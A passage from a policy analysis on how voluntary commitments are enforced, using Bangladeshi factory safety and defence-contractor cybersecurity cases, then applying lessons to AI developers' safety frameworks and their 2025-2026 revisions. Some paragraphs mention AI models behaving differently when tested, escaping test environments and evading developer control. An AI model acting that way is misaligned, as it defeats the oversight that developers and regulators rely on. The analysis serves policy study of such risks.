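The unions could take a brand that broke these promises to binding arbitration, and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. They brought two cases in The Hague in 2016, alleging that brands had not pushed their suppliers hard enough to make repairs or helped them pay for the work. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

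Engineers found more than 80,000 hazards in the first 1,106 factories, an average of over 70 in each. By mid-2018 the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections, and by 2020 more than 90%. Most factories missed their deadlines, often by years. These figures come from the Accord's own inspectors, but the inspectors went back to check repairs, and anyone could read their reports.

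The arbitration clause's contribution is harder to judge. A rival group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to enforce its terms. It still reported 93% of repairs complete when it closed in 2018. Both groups published inspections and cut off factories that refused to cooperate, so those features may have mattered more. Factories that sold to neither group came under a government programme, where repairs went much more slowly. But those factories were often smaller and poorer, so the loss of foreign customers was not the only difference.

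Two independent studies suggest that the pressure helped workers. The economists Bossavie, Cho and Heath compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries and estimated that working conditions improved by about 0.8 standard deviations after the disaster, a large effect. Their estimate covers everything that followed Rana Plaza, including new laws and the Alliance. The economist Laura Boudreau isolated one measure in a randomised trial with 84 of the Alliance's factories. When the buyers enforced a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers, more factories complied, and safety improved slightly with no sign of harm to wages or employment.

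The Accord also left some problems unaddressed. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory it covered, and killed 13 people. The Accord's engineers had inspected the factory, but boilers were outside their remit. The buyers' commercial practices didn't change much either. Mark Anner, who studies labour relations, found that the prices they paid Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13% in the years after the collapse, which probably made the repairs harder to afford.

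### Cybersecurity at defence contractors

American defence contractors that hold sensitive government information must meet 110 security requirements, such as requiring more than a password at login. The original deadline was the end of 2017. For years the Pentagon mostly accepted contractors' own word that they complied. From late 2020, contractors also had to rate their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110 and submit the score.

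Such a score can be badly wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government sent it a subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle. There is no good figure for contractors as a whole, but in a 2022 survey of 300 contractors commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, 87% reported scores below 70. If that is roughly right, many contractors were telling the Pentagon that they fell short and were still winning work.

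A whistleblower sued MORSECORP in 2023 under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law that punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Unusually, the law lets a private person start a case on the government's behalf. An employee files a complaint in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The employee normally receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the department takes over and 25–30% if it doesn't.

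| Defendant | Insider who sued | Settlement | Insider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Former head of cybersecurity | $9 million | $2.61 million |
| Penn State, 2024 | Former chief information officer of a university laboratory | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| Georgia Tech, 2025 | Two members of its cybersecurity team | $875,000 | $201,250 |

Each of these people knew something that a customer could not have seen. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist. The university denied wrongdoing and argued that the research was not confidential. None of the three defendants admitted liability.

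The insider still has to show that the false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Escobar* (2016) that if officials knew about a violation and paid anyway, that is strong evidence that it didn't matter. Aerojet had told officials that it did not fully comply, but its former head of cybersecurity, Brian Markus, alleged that it had disclosed only part of the problem. The company settled on the second day of the trial.

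The Pentagon has meanwhile supplemented lawsuits with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025, at first mostly with self-assessments. In the next phase, scheduled for November 2026, many contractors handling sensitive information would need a certificate from an outside assessor. The certificate lasts three years, and a senior company official must affirm every year that the company still complies. A false affirmation could lead to another False Claims Act suit.

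The contractor chooses and pays the assessor, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. An accreditation body and the government oversee the assessors, which should help, and assessors may not certify companies they have recently advised. It is too early to know whether the certificates are accurate. The settlements don't show whether security has improved, because more suits could mean more violations or just more employees learning of the rewards. Ransomware and insurers' demands have also given contractors reasons to spend more on security since 2017.

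### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Mechanism | Who detects a gap | Who can act | Sanction | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cars, CO2 | New test, then on-board monitors | Researchers, the Commission | The Commission, perhaps from 2030 | None for the gap itself | From 30% to 8% in 2018, slightly wider since, far wider for plug-in hybrids | Strong for the size of the gap, weaker for the causes |
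| Clinical trials | Legal duty, public register | Anyone with the register | The FDA, research funders | Letters, fines never used | Over 90% of 57 warned sponsors reported, and fewer results are missing overall | Moderate for letters, weak for the overall trend |
| Bangladeshi factories | Binding contract, published inspections | Independent engineers | Brands and unions | Loss of customers, arbitration | Over 90% of initial hazards fixed by 2020 | Strong for repairs, moderate for the contract's part in them |
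| Defence contractors | Self-certification, lawsuits, now outside certificates | Insiders, later assessors | The Justice Department and insiders | Triple damages, loss of contracts | None published | Weak |

Where measurements showed progress, someone outside the company could identify the particular cars, trials or factories that fell short. The voluntary programmes for chemical companies and climate targets usually did not allow this, or outsiders had to work it out from data produced under another law. But identifying the shortfalls was not enough to fix them. The Oxford researchers could name every overdue trial in 2019, yet compliance did not improve until someone with authority wrote to the sponsors.

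The size of the maximum penalty seems to have mattered less than whether anyone was likely to act. The FDA's fine of $14,724 a day, which it never imposes, did less than a letter with a deadline. In Bangladesh, the practical threat to factory owners was losing customers, which they would feel within a season. Approval worked similarly for drugs, and for cars' nitrogen oxide emissions after the Volkswagen scandal, because companies could not sell the product without it.

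Progress also tended to be limited to what people measured. Official CO2 figures became more realistic for petrol cars but less realistic for plug-in hybrids, and the Accord's engineers did not inspect boilers. A monitoring scheme therefore needs someone who can extend it when problems appear outside its scope.

Rewards for insiders are the least tested of these features, but unlike the others, they help when outsiders can't check whether a company is complying. The register works because sponsors have to list a trial before its results are known, and fuel monitors work because every car carries one, but nobody outside Aerojet could have checked its network in the same way.

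### What does not carry over to AI

There is no agreed unit for the risk that an AI model will help someone build a weapon or evade its developer's control, whereas fuel is measured in litres and an engineer can see that a fire exit is locked. Even with an agreed unit, carmakers widened the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption to 37% by learning how to do well on the test. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and unlike Volkswagen's engines, it could do so without anyone having programmed it to.

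AI also provides far fewer cases to measure. The Commission has readings from millions of cars, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories, so a change in either shows up in the statistics. Only a handful of AI developers release a few leading models a year. If a safeguard cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, nobody could tell from a decade of experience, because the most likely result either way is no catastrophe. Regulators would have to count lesser failures instead, such as escapes from a test environment. That works only if companies report these failures fully, and California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 of more than 80.

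Procedural promises are a better match, because checking whether a developer ran a test before release is much like checking whether a clinical trial sponsor posted its results. But AI developers have no register of tests. If they had to list each safety test before running it, outsiders could at least see which results were never published. Developers would still choose the tests, and they could leave informal ones off the register.

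Few customers have as much leverage over AI developers as clothing brands had over their factories. A brand could drop one factory out of hundreds and still fill its shops, but a business that depends on a leading model has few alternatives, and if it stops buying, its competitors may not. Governments are an exception, because they are large customers and can write conditions into their contracts. If an agency required a developer to certify that it follows its own safety framework, a false certificate could expose the company to liability under the False Claims Act, and an employee who knew about it would have a financial reason to come forward. California's SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation but does not pay them. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, but only for violations of securities law.

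Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower's reward depends on what the government recovers, so an employee would earn little or nothing by revealing a dangerous shortcut on a research model that no agency had bought.

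## Do companies respond to enforcement by promising less?

A developer that could be punished for breaking its commitments might keep them more carefully, but it might also promise less, word its promises vaguely, or change them before they fall due. California's SB 53 penalises a company for departing from its own framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework says, so the law does little to prevent companies from weakening their commitments in these ways.

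Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened some of their commitments in 2025 and 2026. Competition explains the largest of these changes better than legal risk does, but the law seems to have influenced which documents the companies put their firmest promises in.

### What a precise promise costs

Suppose a developer tests nearly all its models before staff use them, but in 30% of years it misses one. If the state proves a violation, the developer loses $20 million in fines, legal costs and damages. It can promise to test "every model", promise to test "where appropriate", or say nothing.

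Suppose the state could prove a breach of the precise promise half the time. The expected penalty is then 0.3 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $3 million a year. If it could prove a breach of the vague promise only 5% of the time, the expected penalty falls to $0.3 million. Suppose also that customers' trust makes the precise promise worth $2 million a year and the vague one $1.5 million.

| Promise | Value to the company | Expected penalty | Net | Expected penalty with a legal minimum | Net with a legal minimum |
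|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | $2m | $3m | −$1m | $3m | −$1m |
| Vague | $1.5m | $0.3m | +$1.2m | $3m | −$1.5m |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $3m | −$3m |

The vague promise is the most profitable, even though the company does the same testing in every case. If the law required every developer to test each model before internal use, whatever it had promised, a missed test would cost the same under any wording, and the precise promise would become the best choice. This requirement would also make careful testing more valuable. For a company with a vague promise, cutting the chance of a lapse from 30% to 10% would save $2 million a year, compared with $0.2 million without the requirement.

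The figures are invented, and the result depends on the size of the penalty. If the company stood to lose only $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, the precise promise would pay best even without a legal minimum, so fines that small give a company little reason to hedge.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed the company's ASL-3 protections against theft, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The February 2026 version instead recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them.

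The old promise also had an exception, in a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Some employees apparently described the policy as firmer than that. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic staff saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and the commenter's recollection, though only one person's, helps explain why.

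Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It said it could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

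Uncertain test results are new knowledge, and they justify changing the tests. They are a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because the old policy already required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it.

Competition is the more likely explanation for the rewrite, because a $1 million fine under SB 53 is trivial compared with the cost of halting a leading model. But legal risk may also have played a part, since the rewrite came less than two months after the law took effect and a company would rather cite competition than legal risk as its reason.

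Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A company has an incentive to understate its systems' capabilities when a firm promise depends on its own assessment of them.

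In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research. Its May 2025 policy had a similar threshold, which required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the model. If Anthropic could not show that it had the required safeguards, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold does not by itself require a delay. This change made it much easier for Anthropic to admit that it had crossed the threshold, but it also removed the main consequence of admitting it.

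GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfill, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

### Anthropic's smaller revisions

Anthropic's other changes went in both directions, according to the Anthropic changelog.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
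| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| Early April 2026 | The policy states that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | Clarification |
| Late April 2026 | The trust that elects most of the board can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Weaker, but with a definite number |
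| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public risk report | Stronger |
| July 2026 | Faster AI research does not cross the threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing | Narrower |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first activated the standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the biological threats were more likely to come from users who bypassed its safeguards. That may be right, but the timing suggests the company was also adjusting the standard to what it could achieve.

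The July 2026 change to the research threshold also looks convenient, but Anthropic declared the threshold met only four months later. This is evidence that it didn't narrow the definition to avoid crossing the threshold.

### OpenAI's framework and its rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with appropriate safeguards. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. The same model could be medium under the old system and High under the new one.

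OpenAI more clearly reduced its commitments when it dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. It said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would rely on its usage rules instead. But it also added safeguards against misaligned models used inside the company. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new structure was more sensible but "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

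The new version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The public could easily notice a missing announcement, but OpenAI makes the judgement about overall risk itself.

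Competition is the obvious explanation for this clause, since a competitor's conduct triggers it. SB 53 can't have made OpenAI's framework binding at that point, because Governor Newsom signed the law five months later.

The rewriting announced in August 2026 looks much more like a correction than an attempt to reduce legal exposure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company that only wanted to reduce its legal exposure would not need to use that much.

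OpenAI was late, though. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after concluding, on 7 August, that Astra might have reached that level. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The existing framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training continued in August under the new controls. That training complied only if the controls met the Critical standard, which OpenAI had never defined.

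### Separate documents for the law

Companies have responded to legal risk most clearly by publishing documents separate from their existing safety frameworks. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards tied to them. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

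An innocent reason for having two documents is that Anthropic worries about some risks that SB 53's definitions do not cover. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" rather than a statutory one. But a company willing to be held to its more detailed promises could have used them as its legal framework.

Lawyers are recommending similar caution. In June 2026, Pao and colleagues at Cooley advised companies to use "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements, because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. They cited the Cruise case, in which the judge let claims over "Level 4" proceed but not those over "fully driverless". They also suggested checking statements to investors for words such as "all" and "every".

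Plain language does not have to be vague, but a lawyer following this advice would question the word "every" in "We test every model". Pao and colleagues also recommend documenting the factual basis for each claim before making it, which should make the remaining claims more accurate. The advice shows that lawyers see vagueness as protection, but it doesn't show how many developers have followed it.

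### Silence in other fields

Companies sometimes keep quiet about climate goals, a practice known as greenhushing. South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022. Nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of accusations is one possible reason, but the survey cannot show that enforcement caused the silence. Many companies also stopped mentioning their 2020 targets, even though companies that openly missed theirs faced almost no consequences.

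A more direct example comes from Canada, which in June 2024 began requiring companies to have adequate evidence for environmental claims about their business. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, removed almost everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the new law. The timing leaves little doubt that the law led to the removal. Deleting the claims was an improvement if they were false, but the timing doesn't show whether they were.

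Studies of financial disclosure have found mixed results. After Congress gave companies more protection for forward-looking statements in 1995, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson found that high-technology companies published more forecasts. Rogers and Van Buskirk found that companies sued over their disclosures disclosed less afterwards. But Houston, Lin and colleagues studied three legal changes and found that companies made more earnings forecasts when the risk of being sued rose, particularly when they had bad news.

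These findings are compatible. A company can avoid being sued over an optimistic forecast by not making the forecast, but hiding bad news may lead to a worse lawsuit when the news comes out. Liability is therefore more likely to discourage optional promises than warnings. This is a reason to require AI developers to report failed tests and escapes, so that staying silent is also risky.

### Three remedies and their drawbacks

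One remedy is to specify what safety frameworks must contain at a minimum. METR notes that the EU's code of practice goes further than SB 53 by requiring measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers, which would also reduce the disadvantage of being the only careful company.

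The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to choose the right standards. Gallagher answers that lawmakers don't have to write the standards themselves. In American accounting, an expert non-profit writes them and the SEC oversees it. A similar body for AI could update its rules faster than a legislature, but it would need many experts from the companies it regulated. Companies might also do only the minimum the standards required.

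Stricter notice rules could make promises harder to abandon. The law could require developers to give notice before they weaken a commitment, and could keep the old version in force for models already in training. SB 53 lets developers explain a change afterwards. Under the stricter rule, Anthropic could not have excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard eight days before it first applied.

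A waiting period would delay companies that need to correct bad rules quickly, as they sometimes do. Exempting improvements would help, but it is not always clear which changes are improvements. For example, sending full risk reports to fewer employees reduces scrutiny inside the company but may also prevent leaks. Companies might also promise less at the start if they knew their promises would be hard to withdraw.

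The law could also reduce penalties for companies that report their own breaches. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several shortfalls besides its late evaluations. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and others were not designed to establish the safety margin its policy called for. A developer that disclosed similar breaches of its SB 53 framework today would be giving the state evidence for a fine.

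The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. Toffel and Short found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. However, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported were typically minor. An AI developer could similarly admit to filing a report late while hiding a dangerous test result, so any penalty reduction should depend on full disclosure.

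It should also depend on whether the company fixes the problem. After its 2024 disclosure, Anthropic began tracking the gaps in its testing techniques, but it also doubled the interval between evaluations and dropped the fixed safety margin. It may have had good technical reasons for both changes, but a regulator should not treat loosening a rule as fixing a breach of it.
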